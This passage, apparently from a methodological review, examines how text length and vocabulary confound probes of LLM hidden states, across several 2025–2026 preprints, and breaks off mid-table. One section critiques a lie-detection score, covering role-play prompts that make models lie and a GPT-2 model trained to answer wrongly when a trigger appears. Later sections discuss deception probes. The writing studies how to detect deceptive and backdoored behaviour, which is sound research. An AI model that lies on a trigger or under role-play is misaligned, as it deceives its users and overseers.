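The preprint claims that hidden states contain more information for separating reasoning prompts from factual-recall prompts than word statistics do. The margin is small: the hidden-state classifier gets 399 of 400 prompts right (0.998), and the TF-IDF classifier gets 384 (0.960). Some of this margin may come from how models represent words. The TF-IDF classifier learns from about 320 prompts at a time and cannot use a word that appears in none of them. Hidden states represent related words similarly, so a direction learned from prompts about dollars can also work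 for prompts about euros. Averaging the model's input embeddings for each prompt would give a fairer vocabulary baseline.

The results by layer support the same conclusion. At the first layer, the difference-of-means direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992, almost the same as the word-frequency classifier's. After one layer, the last token's representation contains little more than a weighted average of information about individual tokens, which resembles a word count. The rise to 1.000 in later layers could reflect reasoning, but the first-layer score left little room for improvement.

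Nabi also argues that the distinction is essentially one-dimensional, because a single direction, the difference of means, does as well as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions. But a linear probe with two labels also uses a single direction, since it reduces each hidden state to one number, $w \cdot h + b$. The equal scores show only that the difference of means is about as good as the best linear direction. It could still combine several properties, because if the groups differ in vocabulary, length and reasoning, their difference of means is the sum of all these effects.

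The random labels also don't show which property causes the separation with the true labels, because shuffling breaks the labels' connection to vocabulary and length as well as to reasoning. Chance performance shows only that the procedure doesn't create separation when the labels are random.

The difference-of-means direction did best at layer 18, and vocabulary might matter less in deeper layers like this one. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested how far word overlap influences hidden states at different depths. It used triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many words with the original but has another meaning. For "A dog chases a cat", the paraphrase could be "A cat is being chased by a dog" and the distractor "A cat chases a dog". A model passes if the original and the paraphrase are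 closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

Failures were less common in the later layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 but occurred throughout both models, for both averaged and last-token representations. On CounterFact, a dataset whose distractors mostly swap names, last-token representations did consistently worse. Models trained to embed text were almost perfect on these name swaps but still performed poorly when a distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

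In the example, the distractor has as many words as the original, while the paraphrase has three more. If this pattern is common in the datasets, shared length could cause some of the failures that Rizwan and colleagues attribute to shared words. Their test also measures distances between sentences rather than a difference-of-means direction. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that representations in deep layers are independent of wording.

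Nabi suggests also matching the groups on their word-frequency scores. This would probably leave too few prompts, as strict length matching did. An AUROC of 0.991 means that the groups overlap about as little in vocabulary as MATH-500 and PopQA did in length, where strict matching left 20 prompts. It would be better to start with texts that share their vocabulary, as edited pairs mostly do.

Length is less of a problem for another result in the preprint. Nabi ran the same 400 prompts through a public version of the model that had been trained on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. The new direction separated the groups just as well, but its cosine with the old one averaged only 0.45 across layers. Length can't differ between the two models because the prompts are identical. Whatever separates the groups has therefore changed, which is a reason to check a fixed direction like the one Xia and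 colleagues use. But the change could be in how the model encodes maths vocabulary.

### Regression on length

Regression is an alternative that keeps all the texts. Let $s_i$ be the score of text $i$ along a direction, $n_i$ its token count, and $y_i$ its label, with 1 for reasoning and 0 for recall. The researcher fits

$$s_i = a + b\,n_i + c\,y_i + e_i$$

and takes $c$ as the difference between the groups at equal length. This works if the groups overlap in length and the effect of length is close to a straight line. When they barely overlap, the regression has to guess what texts of one group would score at the lengths of the other.

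Suppose the score depends only on length and rises by 1 whenever the length doubles:

| Group | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 10 | 0 |
| Recall | 20 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 80 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 160 | 4 |

The regression estimates $b$ as 0.014 per token and $c$ as 1.5. The estimate of $c$ implies a large effect of reasoning where none exists, because a straight line can't fit a curve that flattens. Using the logarithm of length would give the correct $c$ of 0. But a researcher wouldn't know to do this, because no text has between 20 and 80 tokens, so there is no data on how the score changes in that range. More texts of the same kind wouldn't help. The example is plausible because the positional component also changes quickly at first and then levels off.

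Even with the right curve, poor overlap makes the estimate noisy. If label and length have correlation $\rho$, the variance of $c$ is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if they were uncorrelated, which is about ten times at $\rho = 0.95$.

An advantage of length matching is that its failures are easy to see. Matching MATH-500 and PopQA left 20 prompts, an obvious warning, whereas a regression on the same data would have used every prompt and produced an estimate that looked precise.

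### Correct answers and endorsed answers

Matching is more informative when the groups come from the same source. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether probes for correct answers detect correctness or the model's judgement of its answer. Four models answered maths problems and questions about film actors, then judged whether each answer was right. Correct answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right help separate the two explanations, because a probe that detects correctness should score the first group higher, while one that detects self-judgement should score the second group higher.

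Lu computed a self-judgement direction and a correctness direction from the last token of the answers in one subject, then tested both on the conflicting answers in the other subject. The self-judgement direction had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93 for self-judgement. The correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 for correctness in all eight tests, so it tended to rank wrong answers that the model had judged correct above correct ones. Lu's main measure is the gap between the two AUROCs.

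Length could have contributed to this gap, since rejected answers were sometimes much longer or shorter than endorsed ones. Lu matched them on the combined token count of question and answer. The table shows the results for maths, where the differences were largest. Imbalance is the absolute difference in average length divided by the standard deviation. The share of the smaller group is based on the assumption that matching took equal numbers from both groups, which fits the reported counts.

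| Model | Imbalance before → after | All answers kept | Smaller group kept | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.22 → 0.00 | 37% | 65% | 0.14 → 0.42 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.08 → 0.08 | 47% | 74% | 0.33 → 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.40 → 0.01 | 32% | 100% | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.01 → 0.04 | 18% | 100% | 0.30 → 0.29 |

The gap remained positive in every model after matching. For the film questions, where the imbalance was at most 0.18 before matching, the gap changed by less than 0.03. Length therefore doesn't explain the result, although matching clearly changed the size of the gap in some models. The gap tripled in Llama, which may be because a length difference had hidden part of it or because the answers that could be matched belong to a different kind of problem. It shrank in OLMo, but only 154 answers remained, and the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.33.

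The share of all answers kept after matching is a poor guide to how much the two groups overlap in length. The share of the smaller group that was matched is more informative. Matching kept only 18% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, even though its two groups had almost the same average length beforehand. The model had rejected 168 correct answers and endorsed 1,719 wrong ones, so at most 168 pairs were possible, and matching produced all 168.

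Lu tried several bin widths for this table and chose the one that brought the AUROC of length alone closest to 0.5. This rule is sensible because it doesn't depend on the result of interest. In Nabi's data, it would have favoured bins narrower than ten tokens.

Lu also used regression to remove the effects of answer length and the probability the model assigned to its own answer. All eight gaps were again positive, between 0.18 and 0.75. The overlap in length makes this adjustment more trustworthy than it would be for MATH-500 and PopQA.

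Lu also recomputed the directions from the differences between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the check closest to a comparison of paired texts. Taking differences cancels any constant effect of the question's wording and length. The gaps hardly changed. Nabi's prompts can't be checked this way because no prompt belongs to both groups.

### Captions and narratives

In the last case, matching reversed the result. Nadolskis, Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2026), in *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts*, predicted the brain activity of two people looking at photographs. They used features from an image model and descriptions of the photographs, which they represented by mean pooling over the hidden states of the text-embedding model MPNet. For a description $L$ and image features $V$, they measured how much the image features add:

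$$\Delta_V(L) = r(V+L) - r(L)$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, adjusted for noise in the recordings. A description that predicts brain activity well by itself leaves less for the image features to add.

The descriptions were either short written captions, with about 10 words, or transcripts of people talking about the photograph, with about 41. The table gives the caption value of $\Delta_V$ minus the narrative value in brain areas that respond to scenes:

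| Caption text | Narrative text | Person 1 | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caption | Full narrative | +0.012 | +0.015 |
| Four captions joined | Full narrative | −0.031 | −0.023 |
| One caption | Opening words, cut to caption length | −0.121 | −0.116 |
| One caption | Middle passage, cut to caption length | −0.141 | −0.135 |

Before length matching, narratives seemed to account for more of what the image features predict than captions did, but after matching, captions accounted for more. Most of the change came from the text-only predictions, which improved as the text got longer. The evidence for the reversal is weaker on the 1,000 photographs that both people saw. The differences there were −0.013 and −0.007, and the interval for the second person included zero.

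The three matched comparisons have the same sign, but cutting the narratives produced differences four to six times as large as joining captions did. There is no single length-matched answer, because each way of matching changes something besides length. Four joined captions come from four people, who may repeat the main content or notice different details, while a shortened narrative loses content. Nearly half of the narratives begin with some version of "In this image I can see", which takes up much of a ten-word opening. This can't be the main reason for the large differences, though, since passages from the middle did even worse.

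Nadolskis and colleagues also examined why longer texts predict better. For the first person, the image features added 0.248 when the text was ten random words from each narrative and 0.084 when it was the full narrative. Averaging the embeddings of eight separate ten-word samples lowered the value to 0.120, although MPNet never processed more than ten words at a time, so most of the length effect doesn't require a long input. Averaging may have cancelled noise, as in Mitra and Kumar's formula, but better coverage could also explain the drop, because eight samples cover about 89% of the words in a 41-word narrative.

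Regression couldn't isolate the effect of length here either. Across photographs, image features added less when the narratives were longer. But longer narratives also repeat more words, and when the regression included the share of distinct words, the effect of word count disappeared or slightly reversed. Although the narratives ranged from 4 to 211 words, too few were long and varied or short and repetitive to separate length from lexical variety.

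## Honest and deceptive prompts padded to equal length

Matching by selection discards texts, and shortening them removes content. Padding avoids both problems by adding tokens to the shorter text until the token counts match. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a single-author preprint, used padding to check whether a score that seemed to detect lies was instead detecting longer prompts. Lies still scored higher after padding. But the padding was one word repeated many times, and the score depends on the variety of tokens as well as their number, so the test doesn't rule out length as the explanation.

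### Lies in a role-play

The honest prompts are short, direct questions about simple facts. The lie prompts put the same questions inside a role-play, with instructions that the usual answer is wrong in this story and that the model should stay in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that a model stated correctly when asked plainly and lied about in the role-play.

The hypothesis is that a model lying about something it knows represents both the truth and the falsehood, which should spread its hidden states over more directions. Nyoma measures this spread with a score called residual rank. The lie scored higher than the honest answer for all 18 facts in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all 40 in Qwen 2.5 7B and all 34 in Phi-3 mini. The average score for lies was 1.4 to 2.6 times the average for honest answers.

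The role-play prompts are also much longer. In a multilingual experiment on the smaller Qwen model, honest prompts averaged 42.8 tokens and lie prompts 72.9.

### Residual rank and the number of tokens

To calculate residual rank, Nyoma stacks the hidden states of all tokens at one layer as the rows of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix, $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, measure how far the rows extend along a series of perpendicular directions, starting with the direction in which they extend furthest. Residual rank is one minus the share of the top eight:

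$$\text{RR} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

The final score is the average over all layers.

A matrix with $n$ rows has at most $n$ nonzero singular values. In a text of eight tokens or fewer, the top eight therefore include all the nonzero ones, and the score is exactly zero whether or not the model is lying. In longer texts, the score depends on how much the tokens' hidden states differ. If all $n$ hidden states had the same norm and were perpendicular, every singular value would be equal and the score would be $1 - 8/n$, or 0.50 for 16 tokens and 0.89 for 73. If they were all identical, only one singular value would be above zero and the score would be zero at any length.

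*Layer by Layer* (2025) uses a related statistic, the entropy of a prompt's spectrum, simply to measure how diverse the prompt's token representations are. Conflict between truth and falsehood might increase this diversity, but so might a longer text with more varied words.

In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem for a similar score, which counts the singular values that are not much smaller than the largest one. They use it to detect false or unsupported statements, with an AUROC of 0.67 in Llama 3 8B on one benchmark. They note that long or diverse texts could also raise the score, and that it can't exceed the number of tokens. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that false responses tend to be longer, so token count alone would be a useful baseline for both scores.

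#### The effect of a large first token

A first token with massive activations lowers residual rank and makes it more sensitive to length. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where $M$ is the squared norm of the first token, $R$ is the sum of the squared norms of the others, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the others align with the first. A very large first token therefore produces one dominant singular value, and all the others shrink as a share of the total.

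Suppose that all tokens are perpendicular and that all except the first have a norm of 1. With a first token of norm $m$, the score is $(n-8)/(m+n-1)$. Here are the results for two texts about as long as the honest and lie prompts:

| Norm of the first token | 43 tokens | 73 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| 150 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 1.61 |

Without a large first token, both scores are near their maximum of 1 and length changes them little. A large first token makes the longer text score 61% higher, although nothing in the example represents a lie. We can't use these numbers to estimate the effect in Qwen, because real hidden states overlap and not every layer has massive activations. But they show that length alone could produce a ratio as large as the 1.41 that Nyoma found in both Qwen models. The example can't produce the 2.58 found in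 Phi-3, because its ratio can't exceed 65/35, or about 1.86, however large the first token is.

*Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) subtracts the average hidden state before computing singular values. The code in Harmonic Labs' model card, *Rift* (2026), does not, but subtracting the average would not remove the first token's dominance, just as centering doesn't in CKA.

#### A trigger word in short prompts

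Length could also explain the result of the preprint's first experiment, which Nyoma designed to separate lying from being wrong. One GPT-2 model learned to give wrong answers when the prompt contained a trigger and correct answers otherwise. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. In GPT-2 small, residual rank was 0.165 for the first model's lies, 0.076 for its honest answers and 0.077 for the naive liar. Since both models gave the same wrong answers, Nyoma concludes that the score reflects a conflict with the model's knowledge.

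But in the prompt formats Nyoma describes, only the lies include the trigger. These prompts are short question-and-answer texts, where a few extra tokens matter most. A text of 11 tokens has at most three singular values outside the top eight, and a text of 14 has at most six. A three-token trigger could therefore nearly double the score by itself, and the two conditions without a trigger would score about the same, as they did. Adding a meaningless word as many tokens long as the trigger to the honest and naive-liar prompts would test this.

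### The padding test

For the length control, Nyoma used 20 geographical facts and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Nyoma added repeated "Note:" tokens to the start of each honest prompt until it had as many tokens as the corresponding lie prompt.

| Honest prompts | Honest score | Lie score | Ratio | Pairs where the lie scored higher | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpadded | 0.160 | 0.238 | 1.49 | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |
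| Padded | 0.179 | 0.238 | 1.33 | 20 of 20 | 1.000 |

Padding narrowed the gap by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059. The two groups still didn't overlap, so Nyoma concludes that the gap is due to deception, not length.

The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it looks. Harmonic Labs report a one-sided p-value of about 0.00000095, or $1/2^{20}$, for the padded comparison. This is the lowest value the test can give for 20 pairs, and it means only that all 20 differences had the same sign. Every lie prompt uses the same template, so anything in the template that raises the score would raise it in all 20 pairs.

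### Why repeated filler is not enough

Padding with repeated copies of "Note:" gives both matrices the same number of rows, but the added rows vary much less than rows from 30 different words would, because copies of a token tend to have similar hidden states. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), repeated copies of one word in Qwen3 4B had nearly the same norm at every position, while the norms in ordinary text varied.

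The simplified example shows how much this could matter. The first token again has a norm of 150, the honest prompt has 43 tokens, and the filler adds 30:

| Text | Tokens | Residual rank |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, unpadded | 43 | 0.18 |
| Padded with 30 identical tokens of norm 1 | 73 | 0.18 |
| Padded with 30 copies of the first token's state | 73 | 0.04 |
| Padded with 30 different tokens of norm 1 | 73 | 0.29 |
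| Lie prompt | 73 | 0.29 |

Thirty identical vectors of norm 1 have one nonzero singular value, $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5, so they hardly change the score. In this example, the lie prompt scores higher only because it has more varied tokens. Padding with identical tokens would leave that gap, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that length did not contribute to it.

If the filler tokens became attention sinks, as Yona and colleagues found for long repetitions in Llama 2, the score would fall sharply (third row). Nyoma's padded score rose slightly instead, so this probably didn't happen in most layers. The small rise is consistent with filler tokens that are similar but not identical, which is plausible because "Note:" is probably two tokens and each copy has a different amount of text before it.

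The scores before and after padding are measured, but the explanation that the gap remained because the filler added little variety is an inference from the formula and from experiments on other models. Nyoma doesn't report the singular values of the filler tokens, which would settle the question. Deception could still account for some or all of the remaining gap.

Even if the padding had matched variety perfectly, the lie prompts would still contain role-play instructions and the honest prompts would not. Nyoma raises this problem for a separate experiment, in which a probe trained on lies about geography also detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000. The probe may have learned to recognise the template. To test this, Nyoma trained probes on the role-play and tested them on a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within the same model family. The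 probe therefore probably doesn't rely only on particular phrases, but this result isn't evidence about residual rank, which is a different measure.

#### Filler that changed the representations

Another of Nyoma's experiments gives direct evidence that this filler isn't neutral. It tested whether a probe trained on one model could detect lies in another. The models' hidden states aren't directly comparable, so Nyoma described each state by its cosine similarities to those of 48 fixed prompts.

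Without padding, a probe trained on Qwen reached an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, so the probe ranked almost every honest prompt as more deceptive than the lies. With padding, the distance between honest and lie prompts was 0.35 in Phi-3, compared with about 0.10 in the other two models. Probes still transferred well between those two, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90.

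Nyoma therefore treats the result for Phi-3 as unresolved. Lengthening the honest prompts may have removed a length cue that the probe relied on, or the repeated "Note:" may have altered the hidden states in some other way. Phi-3 also had the largest residual-rank separation ratio of the three models, but nobody knows whether that separation would survive padding, because the padding test of residual rank covered only Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

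### Better controls

A researcher could first measure the effect of length alone by cutting ordinary passages to 43 and 73 tokens, running them through the same model and comparing their residual ranks. If the longer passages' ranks were about 1.5 times as high, length would be enough to explain the unpadded result.

Four other controls compare honest and deceptive prompts more directly. They differ in what they do to the position of the tokens and the context before them:

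| Control | Position | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Varied neutral text before the honest question | Moves the question about 30 places later | Adds unrelated content |
| Honest role-play of equal length | Same in both prompts | Same form, but a true claim instead of a false one |
| Shorter role-play | Moves the lie question earlier | Removes some of the instructions |
| Answer tokens only | Answers start at different positions unless the prompts have equal length | Both prompts still influence the answers |

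#### Varied neutral text

Padding with ordinary prose on an unrelated subject would add both tokens and variety. Each pair should get a different passage, because a single passage could have an unusual effect that all pairs share. Researchers also have to check how varied each passage is, since 30 tokens of prose may be more or less varied than 30 tokens of role-play instructions.

*RoutePrism* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, used a more careful padding procedure. It gave complete prompts exactly the same number of tokens and repeated the test with two forms of padding. One control added text both before and after the material, so that the question started at the same position in both prompts. In that control, the estimated change in correctness was 0.071 with one version of the prompts and −0.017 with the other, and neither differed clearly from zero. Testing only one version would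 not have shown that the sign was unstable. The study examined answers rather than hidden states, but the same procedure would work for either.

Repetition is still common elsewhere. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with a neutral text, repeated until it matched the original length. The paper measured length in words separated by spaces, so the token counts may still have differed.

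#### An honest role-play

An honest prompt could say "In this story, the capital of France is Paris. Stay in character", and its deceptive partner could replace "Paris" with "Lyon". If both names have the same number of tokens, every other word has the same position in both prompts, so the template no longer separates the groups. But the false statement in the deceptive prompt might raise the deception score even if the model never repeats it.

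*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) wrote 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, some of which assign the model a role in both versions. Nyoma's bluffing game is close to this design too. In one version the model has to mislead the user to win, and in the other it has to help a teammate. Nyoma describes the prompts as nearly equal in length, and the lie scored higher in all 24 pairs for Qwen 2.5 7B and all 11 for Phi-3. This is better evidence than the padding test, because neither prompt contains filler and both describe a game. Exact token counts would make it more convincing, since even a small difference in length can produce a perfect ordering if the same version is always longer.

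Using the same template for both texts in a pair can change a result considerably. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a probe meant to detect malicious instructions in banners on a computer screen. The probe distinguished screens with a harmless banner from screens with no banner at an AUROC of 0.993, so it was mostly detecting banners. When the harmless banner matched the malicious one in shape, colour, font, position and approximate length, the AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.718, though this comparison used 20 pairs.

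#### A shorter role-play

Researchers can match the lengths without filler by trimming the role-play prompt to the length of the honest one. But the model may stop lying if the instructions become too short, so researchers have to check its answers again. The facts it still lies about may also not be representative of the full set.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) suggests a way to separate the effect of shortening a prompt from the effect of removing content. It removed details from the prompt in one condition, and in another kept their place but marked them as "not recorded". For the role-play, a researcher could delete a sentence in one version and replace it with a neutral sentence of equal length in the other. If residual rank falls only when the prompt gets shorter, length is the likely cause. If it falls equally in both versions, the content of the sentence matters more.

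#### The answer tokens

Nyoma suggests that a control that uses only the answer could resolve the problem with Phi-3. Leaving out the prompt would keep the filler, the template and usually the first token's huge values out of the matrix. But short answers such as "Sydney" have at most eight tokens, so their residual rank is always zero. The researcher would have to request longer answers of equal length or use fewer than the top eight singular values.

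*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by training probes on only the last token of each response. It also compares honest and deceptive answers within the same speaking style, such as slang or formal prose, so that differences in style can't separate them.

Answer tokens can still carry information about the prompt through attention. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes distinguished honest from deceptive instructions even when applied only to inserted responses that stated no answer and so contained no lie. Scoring the answer therefore works best alongside an honest role-play of the same length. Inserting the same neutral response after both prompts would show how much of the difference comes from the instructions alone.

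## One inserted or replaced word: equal-token edits and aligned positions

Replacing one token with another, such as "Paris" with "Lyon" in the role-play prompts, requires no padding or length correction. Inserting a token is less convenient because it shifts every later token by one position.

With either edit, causal masking keeps the hidden states before the first edited token identical in the two texts, so researchers can check their procedure by comparing these states. If they differ by more than rounding error, one text may have a start marker that the other lacks.

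### What the shared beginning adds to an average

Identical hidden states don't cancel in a pooled comparison unless the texts are equally long. Let text $x$ have $n$ tokens and text $y$ have $m$, with the first $k$ tokens the same in both. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the $k$ shared hidden states, and let $\bar s(x)$ and $\bar s(y)$ be the averages of the remaining ones. Then

$$r_{\text{mean}}(x) - r_{\text{mean}}(y) = \Big(\frac{k}{n}-\frac{k}{m}\Big)\bar p + \Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\bar s(x) - \Big(1-\frac{k}{m}\Big)\bar s(y)$$

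For $k = 20$, $n = 24$ and $m = 30$, the shared beginning has a weight of 20/24 in one average and 20/30 in the other, so 1/6 of it remains in the difference. The three weights are 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3. They add up to zero, so any component that all tokens have in common, such as the global mean, cancels. Rearranging the terms shows what doesn't cancel:

$$\Big(\frac{k}{n}-\frac{k}{m}\Big)\big[\bar p - \bar s(y)\big] + \Big(1-\frac{k}{n}\Big)\big[\bar s(x) - \bar s(y)\big]$$

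The first bracket is the difference between the beginning and the ending of the same text, and it matters only because the lengths differ. The second bracket is the difference between the two endings, which the researcher wants to measure.

If the first token is a sink with a norm of 1,000, it contributes a difference of 1000/24 − 1000/30, or about 8.3. If all other tokens have a norm of 10, they can contribute at most 6.6 together, even if they all point in the same direction.

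The simplest fix is to leave the shared beginning out of both averages. This loses no information about the edit, because the hidden states there are the same in both texts. But one average is then over 4 tokens and the other over 10, so differences in noise and position remain.

Leaving the shared beginning out of the mean also helps when the two texts are equally long. In a pair of 24-token texts, an edit at the 21st token can change only the last 4 hidden states, so the difference between the endings has a weight of 1/6 in a mean over all 24. An edit at the third token can change 22 hidden states, and the weight is 11/12. If both edits changed every hidden state from the edited token onward by the same amount in the same direction, the early edit would appear 5.5 times as large. Anyone who compares two kinds of edit by mean pooling over whole texts therefore has to match the positions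 of the edits as well as the lengths of the texts.

### Reversing a relation or renaming the people

Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, a single-author preprint, used pairs with exactly equal token counts to compare a change of meaning with a change of names. The preprint studies multiple-choice prompts through token covariance maps. For a prompt of $T$ tokens, the hidden states at one layer form a matrix $H$ with $T$ rows and $D$ columns. After subtracting the average row to get $\tilde H$, Eliasof computes

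$$C = \frac{1}{D}\,\tilde H \tilde H^{\top}$$

An entry of $C$ is positive when the representations of two tokens deviate from the prompt's average in similar directions. The average of the entries that link the question's tokens to an answer option's tokens measures how closely the model's representations of the question and that option are related.

The preprint also tracks the effective rank of $C$, which measures how many directions the tokens spread over. In all 14 models, the effective rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose. Seven properties, including token count, option length and the size of the hidden states, together explained 62% of the variance in how far it rose but only 5% of the variance in where the minimum occurred. Claims about the size of such an effect therefore depend more on length matching than claims about its location do.

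Here is one of the matched items:

| Version | Question | Options | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Alice is left of Bob. Who is on the left? | Alice, Bob | Alice |
| Relation reversed | Alice is right of Bob. Who is on the left? | Alice, Bob | Bob |
| People renamed | Clara is left of David. Who is on the left? | Clara, David | Clara |

Eliasof kept only items with the same total token count and the same count for each option in every version. This left 30 items for Pythia 2.8B and 20 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In both models, reversing the relation changed a measure of the late layers more than renaming did, and the layer with the lowest effective rank stayed the same. Length can't explain this result, and neither can the number of changed tokens, because renaming replaces at least four tokens in this item and reversal replaces one.

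But the measure itself could produce the result. It compares the question's covariance with the correct option to its covariance with the wrong one, and a reversal swaps which option is correct. Suppose the covariance with the question is 0.30 for Alice and 0.20 for Bob, so the measure is +0.10 before any rescaling. If the reversal left every hidden state unchanged, the measure would still fall by 0.20, to 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. A renaming that altered the hidden states and moved the two covariances to 0.34 and 0.22 would change the measure by only 0.02.

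Eliasof acknowledges that the measure depends on which answer is correct. Tracking each option by its position in the list would avoid this problem. Until someone repeats the comparison that way and with more than 20 or 30 items, it is weak evidence that these models respond more strongly to the relation than to the names.

### Equal counts under one tokenizer

Eliasof checked the token counts separately for each model. A name that is one token for Pythia may be two for Qwen, so a pair can be valid for only one of the models. The results for the two models may therefore come from partly different items.

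Two tokenizers can also produce the same number of tokens but split the text in different places. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a later year. In the altered version, the first year is 1701. GPT-2 splits these years into two pairs of digits, while Llama 3 splits them into three digits and one:

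| Tokenizer | 1741 | 1701 | Token that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 17 + 41 | 17 + 01 | Second |
| Llama 3 | 174 + 1 | 170 + 1 | First |

The two versions have the same number of tokens under each tokenizer, but the edit begins one token earlier in Llama 3. The last token of the year, where a researcher might read the hidden state, differs between the versions in GPT-2 but is the same digit in Llama 3.

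The split also affected accuracy on the task. GPT-2 small completed all the prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed none correctly. The prompts end in a two-digit token, and Haklay and colleagues presume that Llama 3's training data never contained two such tokens in a row.

### Aligning texts of different lengths

If an edit has to add a word, a researcher can still compare the tokens that have a counterpart in the other sentence. In the door sentences, the first three tokens have identical hidden states, so "open" is the only aligned token that can show an effect. Averaging over all four aligned tokens would divide that effect by four, so it is better to report "open" separately.

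Alignment removes the dilution, but "open" still comes one place later in the negated sentence. Some software lets researchers set position numbers by hand, so they could number the plain sentence 1, 2, 3, 5. With rotary encoding, "open" would then be equally far from "The" in both versions. But a gap in the numbering is an unfamiliar input, and attention would still be divided among a different number of tokens in each sentence.

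Another option is to take the representation at a word in a shared continuation, which works like the closing phrases discussed earlier. The continuation can be a whole sentence, such as "Anna walks to the window". But the effect of negation may be weak at "window" because the word has little to do with whether the door is open.

Paraphrases often have no word-by-word alignment, but parts of them may correspond. For example, "The door" in the original has a counterpart in "Nobody has closed the door". A researcher can average the hidden states within each of the corresponding spans or use only the hidden state at each span's last token. If the spans have different token counts, averaging reintroduces a smaller length effect, which using the last token avoids.

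Equal length doesn't guarantee a useful alignment. If each word is one token, "The door is open" and "Nobody closed the door" have four tokens each, but no position has the same word in both. Subtracting hidden states position by position would compare "is" with "the" and "open" with "door".

### Copying hidden states between texts

Misalignment is easier to notice in activation patching, a method that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

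1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal value with the saved one.

If the model answers "Paris" in the third run but not in the second, the copied value matters for the answer.

If each word were one token, these two prompts would be misaligned. The fourth token is "is" in the first and "in" in the second, so copying the fourth hidden state from the first prompt into the second would replace the state for "in" with the state for "is". The output might then change because the model received the wrong word, not because the copied state held information about Paris. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing the key tokens with an equal number of related ones. The same requirement applies to subtracting hidden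 states by position, where a mistake is harder to spot because subtraction gives a vector even when the positions don't match.

A common alternative is to add random noise to the input embeddings of "Eiffel Tower". This needs no second text, so the positions always match. But it gives the model an input unlike anything in its training, which can change the results. Zhang and Nanda copied values in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL and found a peak effect two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

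Zhang and Nanda found a likely reason in GPT-2 small. The prompts were sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". On clean prompts, the attention heads that copy the answer gave "Mary" an average of 0.58 of their attention. Adding noise to the second "John" split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. When Zhang and Nanda replaced that word with "Mary" instead, the heads worked as before, with the names' roles swapped. The noise therefore disrupted how the model solves the task as well as removing information. They suggest using noise only where token alignment or a lack of similar words rules out replacement.

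Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built the alignment requirement into their software, CircuitKIT. Its fast approximations of patching subtract one run's internal values from the other's at every position, so the two prompts must have the same number of tokens and the model must give its answer at the same position in both. When a tokenizer is available, the software discards pairs that don't align by default, though users can choose to pad the corrupted prompt instead. As with length matching, the texts that remain after discarding may not be typical. The software's automatic word replacement also checks that the new word is a single token for the model under study.

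A successful patch doesn't prove that the alignment was right. Eliasof replaced one answer option with another that had the same number of tokens, then copied only the replacement's hidden states into the original prompt. At the layer used for the main test, the replacement's score relative to the best original option rose by 3.7 on average, and the replacement became the model's top choice in 9.9% of cases.

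Two position controls used equally long spans at other positions, and their effects were only about 0.5 and 0.6 smaller. Controls that copied an unrelated option had effects about 3.5 smaller. Copying the hidden states of the question before the options would have done nothing, since causal masking keeps those states identical. More likely, the position controls put the replacement's hidden states in the wrong place and still raised its score nearly as much. If so, most of the effect depends on the copied content and only a small part on its position.

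### Spans of different lengths in circuit discovery

Haklay and colleagues used spans to make patching work on texts of varying length. They study circuits, the small sets of connections between a model's components that suffice for a task. Automatic methods estimate how much each connection affects the output and usually add up the estimates over all positions. This can hide an important connection, as in these invented scores:

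| Connection | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Sum | Largest effect |
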